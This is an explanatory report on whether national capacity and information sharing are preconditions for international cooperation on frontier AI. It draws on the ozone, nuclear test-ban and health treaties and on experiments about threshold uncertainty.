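# National capacity and information sharing as preconditions for international cooperation on AI

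## What would countries cooperate on, and what does a government need to take part?

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) is anything governments do together about AI, from informal talks between officials to treaties that would limit what companies may build. Much of it now concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The main reason to cooperate is that AI systems and their harms cross borders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, points out that people often use AI systems far from where a company built them, and that companies can relocate to escape strict rules. It also lists drawbacks of coordination, which limits what a state may decide for itself and can require long negotiations between countries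 with different priorities.

A few private companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI, so government officials may have to negotiate over a technology they cannot assess on their own. It is unclear how much this explains the state of cooperation, since conflicting interests can also keep governments from cooperating, however much they know.

### Who knows what about frontier AI

Few companies and laboratories train frontier AI systems, and most of these developers are in the United States or China. Industry produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index. The United States accounted for 59 notable models and China for 35. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the "notable" label, defines it broadly to include any model that set a benchmark record, drew over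 a million monthly users or cost more than $1 million to train, among other grounds.

Developing a leading model costs far more. Bengio and colleagues estimate the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, and it has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Independent researchers cannot afford to repeat such work to check it, and public budgets are small beside private ones. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that the US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 alone.

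Developers therefore know things that officials do not, such as what data they used, which safety problems came up during development and how a model did in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues add that developers have internal systems more capable than anything on sale. Developers have good reasons to withhold some information, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a model secure, but they are withholding more than they used to. Stanford HAI found that for several of the largest systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developers no longer disclose training code, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size of the dataset or the length of training. Legislators increasingly ask companies to explain AI to them. Industry's share of witnesses on AI has risen from 13% to 37%, while academia's has fallen to 15%.

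This is a case of information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows much more than another. In principal–agent theory, the standard account of such situations, a principal relies on a better-informed agent, and the problem is getting the agent to disclose what it knows. The theory assumes that the principal can judge the facts once they are disclosed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) disputes that assumption, because disclosure helps only a recipient who can understand the information. Regulators mostly have what sociologists call interactional expertise, enough to hold a credible conversation with developers but not to build the systems themselves. The harder a system is to understand, the less regulators learn from such a conversation.

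Some facts are unknown even to developers, who cannot always predict what a new model will do or explain why it produced a given output. A government that obtained every document a developer has would still face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": acting early may produce useless or harmful rules, while waiting for proof may leave society unprotected.

Information has to pass between developers, governments and the people affected by AI, many of whom never chose to use it. These people find out what a system does once it is in use in an office, clinic or school. Good test results before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in the real world, so the experience of those affected is evidence that neither developers nor governments can produce alone. Most of them are not consulted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026),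 a statement of agreement among AI researchers, acknowledges that much of the world takes no part in its discussions, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI.

Several kinds of institution carry information between these groups or between states. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, survey most of them:

- AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate frontier AI for their governments.
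- The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024 without China, links such bodies.
- The AI summits, a series that started at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, gather governments and companies.
- The International AI Safety Report and a United Nations scientific panel assess the evidence for policymakers.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, have issued principles for AI.
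- The G7 group of large democracies has drawn up a voluntary code of conduct.
- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024.
- ISO, IEC and IEEE, three international standards bodies, write technical standards.

Kerry and colleagues regard having many overlapping bodies work on AI as an advantage. They argue that no single government or body has the capacity to handle AI alone, and that overlapping bodies can adapt faster than one central authority.

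### From talking to binding limits

Some of the ways governments might cooperate through these institutions are much more demanding than others. From least to most demanding, the forms of cooperation are talking, exchanging information, using common tests, adopting common standards, notifying each other of incidents, and agreeing to binding limits with verification.

Talks let governments share their concerns without promising anything. US President Donald Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Talks can also lead to parallel statements. In 2024, Xi and then US President Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How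 the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, stress that neither side made its policy depend on the other's. Even talks need a shared vocabulary, though. The analyst Paul Triolo expected the first US–China meeting to attempt little beyond basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

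A government can share only the information it has. That information may be harmless, such as testing methods, which the US–China dialogue is meant to cover according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that the two countries share more sensitive information, namely where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. A government may know little about those internal systems beyond what developers have told it.

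In common tests, specialists from different countries work on the same system. The UK and US institutes agreed to share information, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats this arrangement as a base for wider collaboration. Common tests also make results comparable. Without them, two governments that measure the same model differently may mistake a difference in method for a disagreement about risk.

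Common standards turn a shared method, such as how developers manage risk or document a system, into a written norm. States can adopt the same standard while keeping different laws. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, a progress report that predates the current generation of systems, cautioned that cooperation does not mean "complete global harmonization". It also identified friction over who leads the writing of standards, which has little to do with expertise. The mostly Western governments in its forum let industry lead, while in China the state has the central role.

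With mutual notification, a government promises to warn others when an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. The September 2026 agreement includes a channel for this purpose, but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Setting up a channel is easier than the work needed before a government can use it, because somebody has to notice the incident, report it to the government and judge how serious it is. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, examined public information on 24 countries. It found that fewer than 30% of them had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

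Binding limits require the most of governments, because each state must restrain its own developers and then convince its rivals that it has done so. In the regime that Barnett describes, states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They also track the production of new chips and restrict research that would let developers get round the ban. All of these measures are open to verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that verification can reveal sensitive information to inspectors. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites under them despite deep mutual distrust.

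Proposals differ on how far along this scale to aim. MacCarthy and Schonander want the US–China dialogue to remain a regular exchange among technical experts, without bargaining or the aim of a treaty. Barnett sees the same exchange as groundwork for later verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a staged plan of that kind, in which the two powers first exchange information, then pilot verification systems, and only then conclude a formal agreement. Practice has been less orderly, since the United States and China agreed on the dialogue and an incident channel at the same summit.

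### Four parts of national capacity

National capacity is a government's ability to understand AI, test it, make decisions about it and carry them out. Diplomacy depends most on strategic understanding, which means that ministers and senior officials know what AI can do, how fast it is changing and what that means for their country. Technical evaluation requires specialists who can test systems and interpret the results. Making decisions requires a person or body with the authority to enter into international commitments for the state and to impose requirements on domestic developers. Carrying out those decisions requires laws, staff, money and inspectors.

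A government can have one of these without the others. Bengio and colleagues observe that some institutions struggle to build the technical skill to engage with AI research, while others may not yet have grasped the scale of what is happening. Most of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues studied were better prepared in institutions and organisation than in technical evaluation and verification. An expertise–authority gap arises when the people who can assess AI are not the people who can make decisions about it.

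National capacity does not include the ability to build frontier AI. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of states with little AI industry of their own, concludes that these states cannot realistically catch up in training and that their main need is instead the capacity "to evaluate, contain and operate whatever models they can obtain". They would still depend on developers, because evaluation requires a government to build the skill and a developer to provide the access, as *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) notes.

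Set against the forms of cooperation, the four parts suggest the following pattern. The entries are inferences from what each activity involves, not measurements.

| Form of cooperation | Strategic understanding | Technical evaluation | Authority to decide | Ability to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | Basic | None | To speak for the state | Little |
| Exchanging information | Basic | Helpful for reading what arrives | To obtain and release information | Secure channels |
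| Common tests | Helpful | Essential | To get access to systems | Testers and computing power |
| Common standards | Helpful | Essential for drafting | To adopt them, if they become law | Compliance checks, if they become law |
| Mutual notification of incidents | Essential for judging severity | Essential for recognising incidents | To make developers report | Staff on constant duty |
| Binding limits with verification | Essential | Essential | To restrain developers and admit inspectors | Monitoring, inspection and enforcement |

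Even a modest exchange of information may require authority, because a government may have to obtain facts from a company and pass them to a foreign state, which specialists cannot do on their own initiative. Technical skill is easier to borrow. A country without an AI institute might rely on an ally's tests or on a scientific assessment. When the table lists technical skill as "essential", it therefore means that somebody the government trusts must have it.

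### What "precondition" means

Calling national capacity a precondition for cooperation can mean several things. Capacity is necessary if cooperation never happens without it, and sufficient if cooperation always follows from it. It is merely helpful if cooperation can happen without it but is then less common or works less well.

Suppose two neighbours plan to share a car. A driving licence is necessary for each of them but not sufficient, because they may still quarrel over who pays for petrol. A garage would be helpful but not necessary. Each neighbour needs the licence only by their first turn at the wheel, so they can sign their agreement in March while one of them is still taking lessons.

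Each meaning calls for different evidence. One clear case of a government cooperating successfully without the capacity would show that the capacity was not necessary for that form of cooperation. To show that capacity is not sufficient, it is enough to find one capable government that refused to cooperate. Governments may well refuse for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as conflicting interests or the absence of a crisis that forces them to act. Showing that capacity helps is hardest, because it requires comparing governments that differ in little besides capacity.

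In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests. They were still developing and testing seismic methods to verify it in 1988, in a joint experiment that *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites as a case of adversaries working together on verification. The chip-monitoring mechanisms in Barnett's regime are also still at the stage of prototypes and demonstrations. States could in principle agree on limits before such mechanisms were ready, but a rival would have little reason to rely on the limits until the mechanisms worked.

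## Must a government understand AI before it can cooperate?

The claim that national capacity must come before cooperation rests on three premises: a government must know its own interests before it can bargain over them, its view of AI must stay stable enough for an agreement to last, and it must be able to carry out the agreements it signs. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues for the first two in two essays on middle powers, which are the advanced or large economies, other than the United States and China, that do not lead in building frontier AI.

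### Knowing what to ask for

Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that most middle powers do not grasp how fast AI is advancing and bargain badly as a result. His main evidence is their reaction to the US "diffusion framework", a rule the Biden administration published in January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers and let only the top tier import advanced AI chips without limit. India was in the second tier, and European Union members were split between tiers. Leicht would have expected governments that understood the stakes to protest, threaten and offer concessions at the highest level. Instead, officials dealt with the rule at fairly low levels and the public hardly noticed it. His one exception is the United Arab Emirates, which had the money to buy chips and the energy to run them, and negotiated with Washington until the rules changed.

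This evidence is weaker than it looks. Two European commissioners did respond, issuing a joint statement of concern on the day the rule came out. Governments that kept quiet may have been waiting for the next president, since the Biden administration published the rule a week before leaving office and companies had months to comply. Those that waited lost little, because the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before the compliance date. We therefore cannot infer much from a government's silence about whether it understood the rule.

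Leicht's reasoning about bargaining does not depend on this example. He argues that a government that underestimates the value of access to AI will not make lasting concessions to get it. He compares this to going back to 2015 to sell shares in the chip company Nvidia, when few buyers would have paid for the coming boom. The United States therefore also loses from its partners' ignorance, because they will concede little for what it offers.

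In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise and international policy, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) asked how officials define their country's interests in a subject they do not understand. He argued that they turn to "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. These experts explain to officials how a physical or social process works and what would follow from acting on it, rather than guessing at a rival's intentions. They may tell officials where the national interest lies, or describe the problem so that officials can work it out. When one network advises several governments, their policies tend to converge.

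On this account, ministers need not understand AI themselves, as long as they trust somebody who does. But Haas also argued that how far states follow experts depends heavily on the distribution of power. In the same journal issue, a study of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War found that experts could agree only in areas removed from politics.

A stronger objection is that governments may learn their interests by negotiating. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes treaty-making as a process in which parties "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover their interests". Much of this happens inside each government. For the first ozone treaty, for example, the State Department drafted the US position and then had to clear it with nine other bodies, including NASA and the trade representative. Developing countries have fewer officials to spare for such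 work and may rely on the judgement of whoever they send to negotiate. Negotiation can thus make up for some missing knowledge, but it probably does so least for the governments with the fewest staff.

Both of Leicht's essays predate the events of 2026, and his description of middle powers now holds only in part. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 paper for the London institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), still found the diplomatic channels that would negotiate AI agreements "largely unaware of AI's implications". This is not quite independent confirmation, since the passage follows Leicht's argument closely and the paper cites him elsewhere. But Wilkinson and colleagues also report that middle powers have become anxious about their access to frontier AI, the concern Leicht found missing, and that this anxiety has made them less keen on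 strict governance. If that is right, some governments have gained strategic understanding and become less willing to accept limits.

### Holding a steady view

Leicht's essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance* is about what he calls "a priori" governance, meaning treaties and institutions that states create before very powerful AI arrives. He expects governments to change their minds about AI several times during the months or years that such negotiations take. Talks that begin with deepfakes, copyright or jobs may end with misuse and strategic advantage, and each change reopens what the parties had settled.

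His precedent is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical legislation on a marginal subject. Once AI became prominent, governments started to treat the Act as economic policy with some bearing on security, and decisions moved from ministry advisers to ministers and heads of government. These leaders had little reason to trust compromises that others had reached with different priorities, and the Act almost failed. It did eventually pass, so the example shows only that shifting views make agreement harder.

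The political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) sets out the standard theory of how domestic politics shapes such talks. It describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and one with their own constituents. A country's "win-set" is the set of agreements its constituents would ratify, and two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. A leader who signs an agreement outside the win-set will break it because others at home refuse to honour it, which Putnam calls involuntary defection.

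Ratification in this sense includes more than a vote in parliament. Putnam's examples include trade unions that refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. By the same reasoning, a government could sign an agreement on AI and then fail to carry it out because the country's AI developers would not cooperate.

Putnam's theory gives the capacity-first argument some support. The win-set, the range of agreements that constituents would accept, is smaller when they see little harm in having no agreement. A government that thinks AI is unimportant will see little harm in that, so it will accept few agreements. But greater awareness can also shrink the win-set. When an issue becomes political, it often draws in groups that worry less about the talks failing, as happened on both sides of the Panama Canal negotiations in the 1970s.

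A government can also sign an agreement without a settled view. Putnam gives the example of a country choosing between treaty A, treaty B and no treaty, where 45% of constituents would accept only A, 45% only B, and 10% either. Each treaty would beat no treaty by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can agree to whichever one the other side prefers. If 90% would accept only A, the negotiator can agree only to A. A divided country may therefore find it easier to reach an international agreement than a united one.

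An agreement can also survive a change of view if the parties can revise it. Chayes and Chayes describe several ways to do this without renegotiating the whole treaty, such as putting technical rules in an annex that the parties can change by vote. More knowledge would not prevent every kind of instability. The UN negotiations on the law of the sea had lasted more than ten years when a new US administration rejected the result. The United States also left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after a change of president, although its officials had been studying the Iranian programme for many years.

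### Carrying out what was signed

Some treaties need almost no capacity to carry out. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Only states test nuclear weapons, and even a poor state can refrain. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% is harder to carry out. Power companies and drivers produce the emissions, so the government must pass laws, write detailed regulations, make technical judgements and pay for enforcement. A treaty limiting frontier AI would be similarly hard to carry out, since private developers train the systems.

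Chayes and Chayes conclude that when states break treaties, the cause is less often a deliberate choice than ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that social and economic change takes. Even rich states have trouble controlling private companies. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, despite those countries' export controls.

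*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) replied that this conclusion rests on a biased sample, because states choose which treaties to sign and mostly choose undemanding ones. Downs and colleagues compare these states to school orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsal time but still make few mistakes because they have switched to easier music. They judge a treaty by its depth, which they define as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

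In one model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. The deeper the agreed cut, the more a country gains by cheating, and this temptation grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the general result is that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

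Downs and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of the main naval powers, as a real case of deliberate cheating. The treaty allowed battle cruisers to be converted into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons each. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%. Navies that could build such ships certainly knew how to measure their weight, so a lack of technical knowledge does not explain the excess.

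The two accounts apply to different treaties, so they conflict less than they seem to. Lack of capacity is a good explanation when poor countries fail at modest duties such as reporting data, but it explains little when capable countries can gain by cheating. Among the mostly European parties to a 1999 protocol on air pollution, greater political capacity had no positive effect on compliance.

The form of a rule also affects how much capacity a government needs. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit or more. Governments then switched to requiring separate ballast tanks. Port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues take this as proof that penalties matter.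 A port official can also check a certificate far more easily than anyone can watch a tanker in mid-ocean. For AI, a limit on the size of a data centre would be easier to check than a rule about how a model must behave.

### The ozone layer: agreement first, capacity later

Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer before most of them could measure the chemicals they had promised to cut. The parties to the Vienna Convention of 1985 agreed to cooperate on research, information and policy as far as their means allowed, but the convention set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50% cut by the end of the century in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 the parties raised this to a complete phase-out by 2000.

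According to Chayes and Chayes, only about half of the Montreal Protocol's members had fully complied with the duty to report their CFC consumption four years after the agreement. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that lacked the knowledge to collect the data. The parties had already set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to help developing countries meet the cost of compliance. When the Fund's secretariat opened in January 1991, only 21 developing countries had ratified the Protocol, according to a Multilateral Fund booklet (2005). The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) joined the Fund's work that June and, according to its *Who we are*, has since strengthened the national ozone units, the government offices that run the phase-out in each country. By 2005, 131 countries had such an office.

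Every country has ratified the Protocol. MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations, cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its pre-1980 level by the middle of this century if countries fully carry out the Protocol. Work on capacity continues, and in 2025 the Multilateral Fund introduced a tool that lets countries simulate how different policies would affect their emissions of a newer group of chemicals.

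This history shows that not every government needs capacity before it signs. But a few governments had a great deal of it, so the history does not show that they could have agreed without any. The United States, for example, could draw on NASA and NOAA. The scientific case against CFCs also grew much stronger between 1985 and 1987.

Rival explanations are also somewhat persuasive. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so the later talks took place in something close to a crisis. Downs and colleagues cite economists who concluded that the Protocol largely formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. On that view, capacity mattered little in 1987 because the treaty required little. This fits the original 50% cut better than the later complete phase-out, which also covered countries that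 needed outside money to comply.

### Nuclear testing: experts first, agreement later

In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to establish whether outsiders could detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships, with inspections of doubtful events, could identify underground explosions down to about five kilotons. Diplomats then opened negotiations on this basis at the end of October.

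The experts had good seismic records of only one underground nuclear explosion, a small American test in Nevada in 1957. The United States carried out several more in October 1958, and the new records showed that explosions produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so many more of them would look like earthquakes. When American negotiators presented these data in January 1959, their Soviet counterparts refused to reopen the Geneva findings. American scientists then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which added to the doubts.

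Better knowledge thus upset the experts' agreement within months, much as Leicht predicts for AI. In 1963 the governments settled for a narrower test ban that each could monitor with its own equipment. It left out underground explosions, which were the hardest to detect. Technical doubt and a dispute over inspections both helped prevent a broader ban. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, partly because it feared spying. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both leaders a strong motive to reach some agreement.

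Governments did not agree to ban all nuclear tests until 1996. An international group of seismologists had been designing a monitoring network and trying out parts of it since 1976, so much of the technical work was done before the final negotiations. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 337 monitoring facilities. Their data go to national data centres, where each government's specialists can study them, and the treaty leaves it to governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. A country without trained analysts has a right to the data but can do little with them, so the treaty's organisation trains staff for these centres.

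The treaty has still not entered into force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Both governments are among the best at detecting nuclear explosions, but that capacity has not been enough to get them to ratify.

### Health: capacity as a treaty duty

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, require each state to be able to detect, assess, report and respond to disease outbreaks. Governments added this requirement when they revised the regulations in 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic. States had until June 2012, five years after the revised regulations took effect, to build this capacity.

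Only about a fifth of the states said they had met the deadline. The regulations allowed extensions. Sixty-four states had reported by November 2014 that they had the required capacities, while 81 had asked for more time and 48 had not told the World Health Organization what they intended. By then Ebola was spreading through three West African countries with weak systems for tracking disease. The regulations had called on states to help each other with money and expertise, but had created no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund to pay for that help.

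Covid-19 then tested whether measured capacity predicts how well a country copes. The 2019 Global Health Security Index scored the preparedness of 195 countries and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, but both suffered heavy losses. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

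Later work was more favorable to the scores. Ledesma and colleagues pointed out in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 that countries with high scores tend to have older populations and to record more of their deaths. After adjusting for both, they found that better-prepared countries had lost fewer people. Neither factor easily explains the United States, which ranked first but did worse than most other rich countries.

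A count of a country's AI institutes, laws and testing laboratories may not predict what its government will do in an emergency, because decisions are harder to score in advance than laboratories.

### Conflicting interests

Many writers on AI doubt that ignorance is the main obstacle to cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues write that international AI governance has failed because of the political economy of AI, not a lack of foresight. Leicht makes a similar argument in his essay on governance. The United States trains most frontier models and can regulate them at home, so it needs little from other governments. Verification would require both the United States and China to open confidential systems to outsiders. According to Leicht, both countries are guarding these systems more closely as they come to appreciate their strategic value.

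In Leicht's account, understanding AI better has made the leading powers less willing to accept verification. The US government is among the best informed about AI, yet he finds it uninterested in a treaty. This and middle powers' new anxiety about access are good evidence that strategic understanding does not by itself produce cooperation.

Governments' interests may still change with what they know. Haas would say that officials' idea of the national interest depends on how they understand the problem. A government that concludes it could lose control of its own AI systems has a new reason to accept limits. Formal models and experiments are a more direct way than these histories to study whether such knowledge makes rivals hold back.

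Events in 2026 partly support Leicht's pessimism. He expected the United States to limit its dealings on AI to bilateral agreements and to view anything led by China with suspicion. The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 are bilateral, but they show more willingness to work with China than he expected. Neither limits what a developer may build, so his judgement that preventive treaties are out of reach still holds.

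### Waiting for a crisis

If interests are the obstacle, a crisis might change them. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress toward cooperation may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, for example after AI failures freeze financial markets or a developer loses control of a system. A crisis forces faster decisions and weakens those who would otherwise block them. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed on nuclear safety rules that Cold War tensions had delayed. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, they set up the Financial Stability Board and wrote stricter international rules on bank capital.

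Leicht expects the same pattern for AI and calls it "a posteriori" governance. His possible triggers include AI-assisted attacks with pathogens, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors and an arms race that becomes too expensive for those in the lead. The last resembles the origin of the Washington Naval Treaty, which came about when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need of more ships. Any agreement would be narrow, and leaders would reach it in a hurry. He warns that the Treaty of Versailles was also written in such conditions, and that experts were pushed aside and the results were disastrous.

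The historical cases partly support this view. SARS helped push through the health regulations, and the Cuban missile crisis came shortly before the 1963 test ban. But governments signed the Vienna Convention before they knew of the ozone hole, and no comparable emergency preceded the 1996 treaty. Crises can also pass without much effect, as Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge, and the opportunity to act is lost as attention moves on. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht doubts that middle powers will get a wake-up call at all, because economic decline tends to be gradual.

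Writers who expect cooperation to wait for a crisis still want governments to build capacity in the meantime. Wilkinson and colleagues find that crisis responses work best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency could host negotiations after Chernobyl, and the Financial Stability Board grew out of an earlier forum. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want AI institutes to have formal duties in an emergency. Leicht wants governments to reach a similar level of awareness before a crisis and to keep narrow, workable proposals ready. A government that does neither may have to accept rules that others write. Poorer countries had little say in the financial reforms after 2008, although the crisis had hit them too.

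### Capacity before, during and after agreement

In all three histories, many governments signed before they could do everything the treaty required. A few influential countries already had expertise, and how much was needed depended on the treaty. A promise to cooperate on research required little, but a ban on underground tests required a way to detect violations, and in 1958 nobody had a method that still looked adequate after a month of new data.

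Research on CFCs strengthened the case for cuts during the ozone talks by making a shared danger clearer. Research on seismic signals had the opposite effect on the test-ban talks, because it made it look easier for a rival to cheat. Learning more about AI could help or hinder cooperation, depending on whether governments learn about dangers they share or about how easily others could hide a violation. The ozone treaties were also easier to adjust, since they began with a general promise and added stricter limits as the evidence grew.

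Once states had signed a treaty, their ability to carry it out depended in large part on money. The ozone and health treaties both imposed duties that many poorer states could not meet. The ozone regime funded staff and projects, while the health regulations largely left states to find the money themselves. But the health regulations also required much more of states, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of funding.

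All three cases also ended in a treaty. If ignorance hinders cooperation mainly by keeping talks from starting, as Leicht believes, cases that ended in a treaty would not show this. They therefore cannot rule out that governments need some strategic understanding to begin talks.

Another reason for caution in applying the ozone model to AI is that AI keeps changing. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and CFCs did not change in that time. Developers release new frontier AI systems every few months, so a government that signed an agreement before it understood AI would have to keep learning just to carry out its original promise.

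## Does better information make rivals more willing to hold back?

Better information makes rivals more willing to hold back in some models and experiments and less willing in others, depending largely on what they learn. A government could learn more about the shared danger, a rival's progress, which countries will gain from an agreement, or whether a rival is keeping its promises. Most of the research concerns climate treaties and technology races in general, so applying it to AI takes some care.

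### The shared danger

Suppose that ten states can each give up between 0 and 20 units of something valuable, such as computing power for training AI. Each unit a state gives up lowers its payoff by 1. If the ten together give up too little, a disaster lowers every state's payoff by 40.

Suppose also that the states know that 100 units are enough, and agree to give up 10 each. A state that cuts its share by one unit saves 1 and loses 40, because the total falls to 99. Even a state that drops out saves only 10. Restraint therefore holds once the states have agreed on it. They need to agree because a state that expects nothing from the others will give nothing, since it cannot prevent the disaster alone.

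Now suppose that the amount needed could be anything from 0 to 200, with every value equally likely. Each unit then lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 200. That is worth 40/200, or 0.2, to the state that gives it up, but the unit costs that state 1. Every state therefore gives nothing, and the disaster happens. Each would have been better off if all had given 20, since this would have cost it 20 and saved it 40. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* says that nature enforces the agreement when the threshold is known. This enforcement fails when the range of possible thresholds is wide enough.

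Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip that anyone bought earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, and nobody had to keep to them. Ten groups played each of four versions:

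| What was uncertain | Chips needed | Loss per student | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

When the students knew the threshold, 98% of them contributed at least as much as they had pledged. Each of the two failures was due to one student who gave far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, the groups proposed higher targets, about 167 chips on average, but then bought about half as many chips as the groups that knew it. Between 75% and 82% of students gave less than they had pledged. In a questionnaire afterwards, they explained that they had used their proposals to get others to contribute. Ambitious pledges are therefore weak evidence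 that governments intend to hold back.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the roughly €5 a student gained by buying no chips instead of 15. With AI, governments disagree about whether a disaster would happen at all. In the ten-state example with a known threshold of 100, dropping out saves 10, so a state will hold back only if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the danger is real. Evidence that a danger exists could therefore matter as much as evidence about where it begins.

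How much uncertainty can cooperation survive? In theory there is a sharp dividing line, which is the loss divided by the net cost of the last unit. In the experiment this was €15 divided by €0.95, or a range of 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five versions of the game with 100 students in each. The results for the known threshold and for the range of 100 to 200 match those of 2012 so exactly that they are probably the same data. The new evidence comes from three narrower ranges:

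- With a threshold between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups removed the risk entirely, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss.
- With a threshold between 140 and 160, no group avoided it.
- With a threshold between 135 and 165, no group avoided it either.

The ten states will give nothing unless the range of uncertainty is narrower than 40 units, the width of a range from 80 to 120. If research halved the original uncertainty, to a range of 50 to 150, each unit would be worth 0.4 instead of 0.2 and the states would still give nothing. Better evaluations of AI could similarly reduce uncertainty for years without changing what governments do, until a further reduction changed their behavior quickly.

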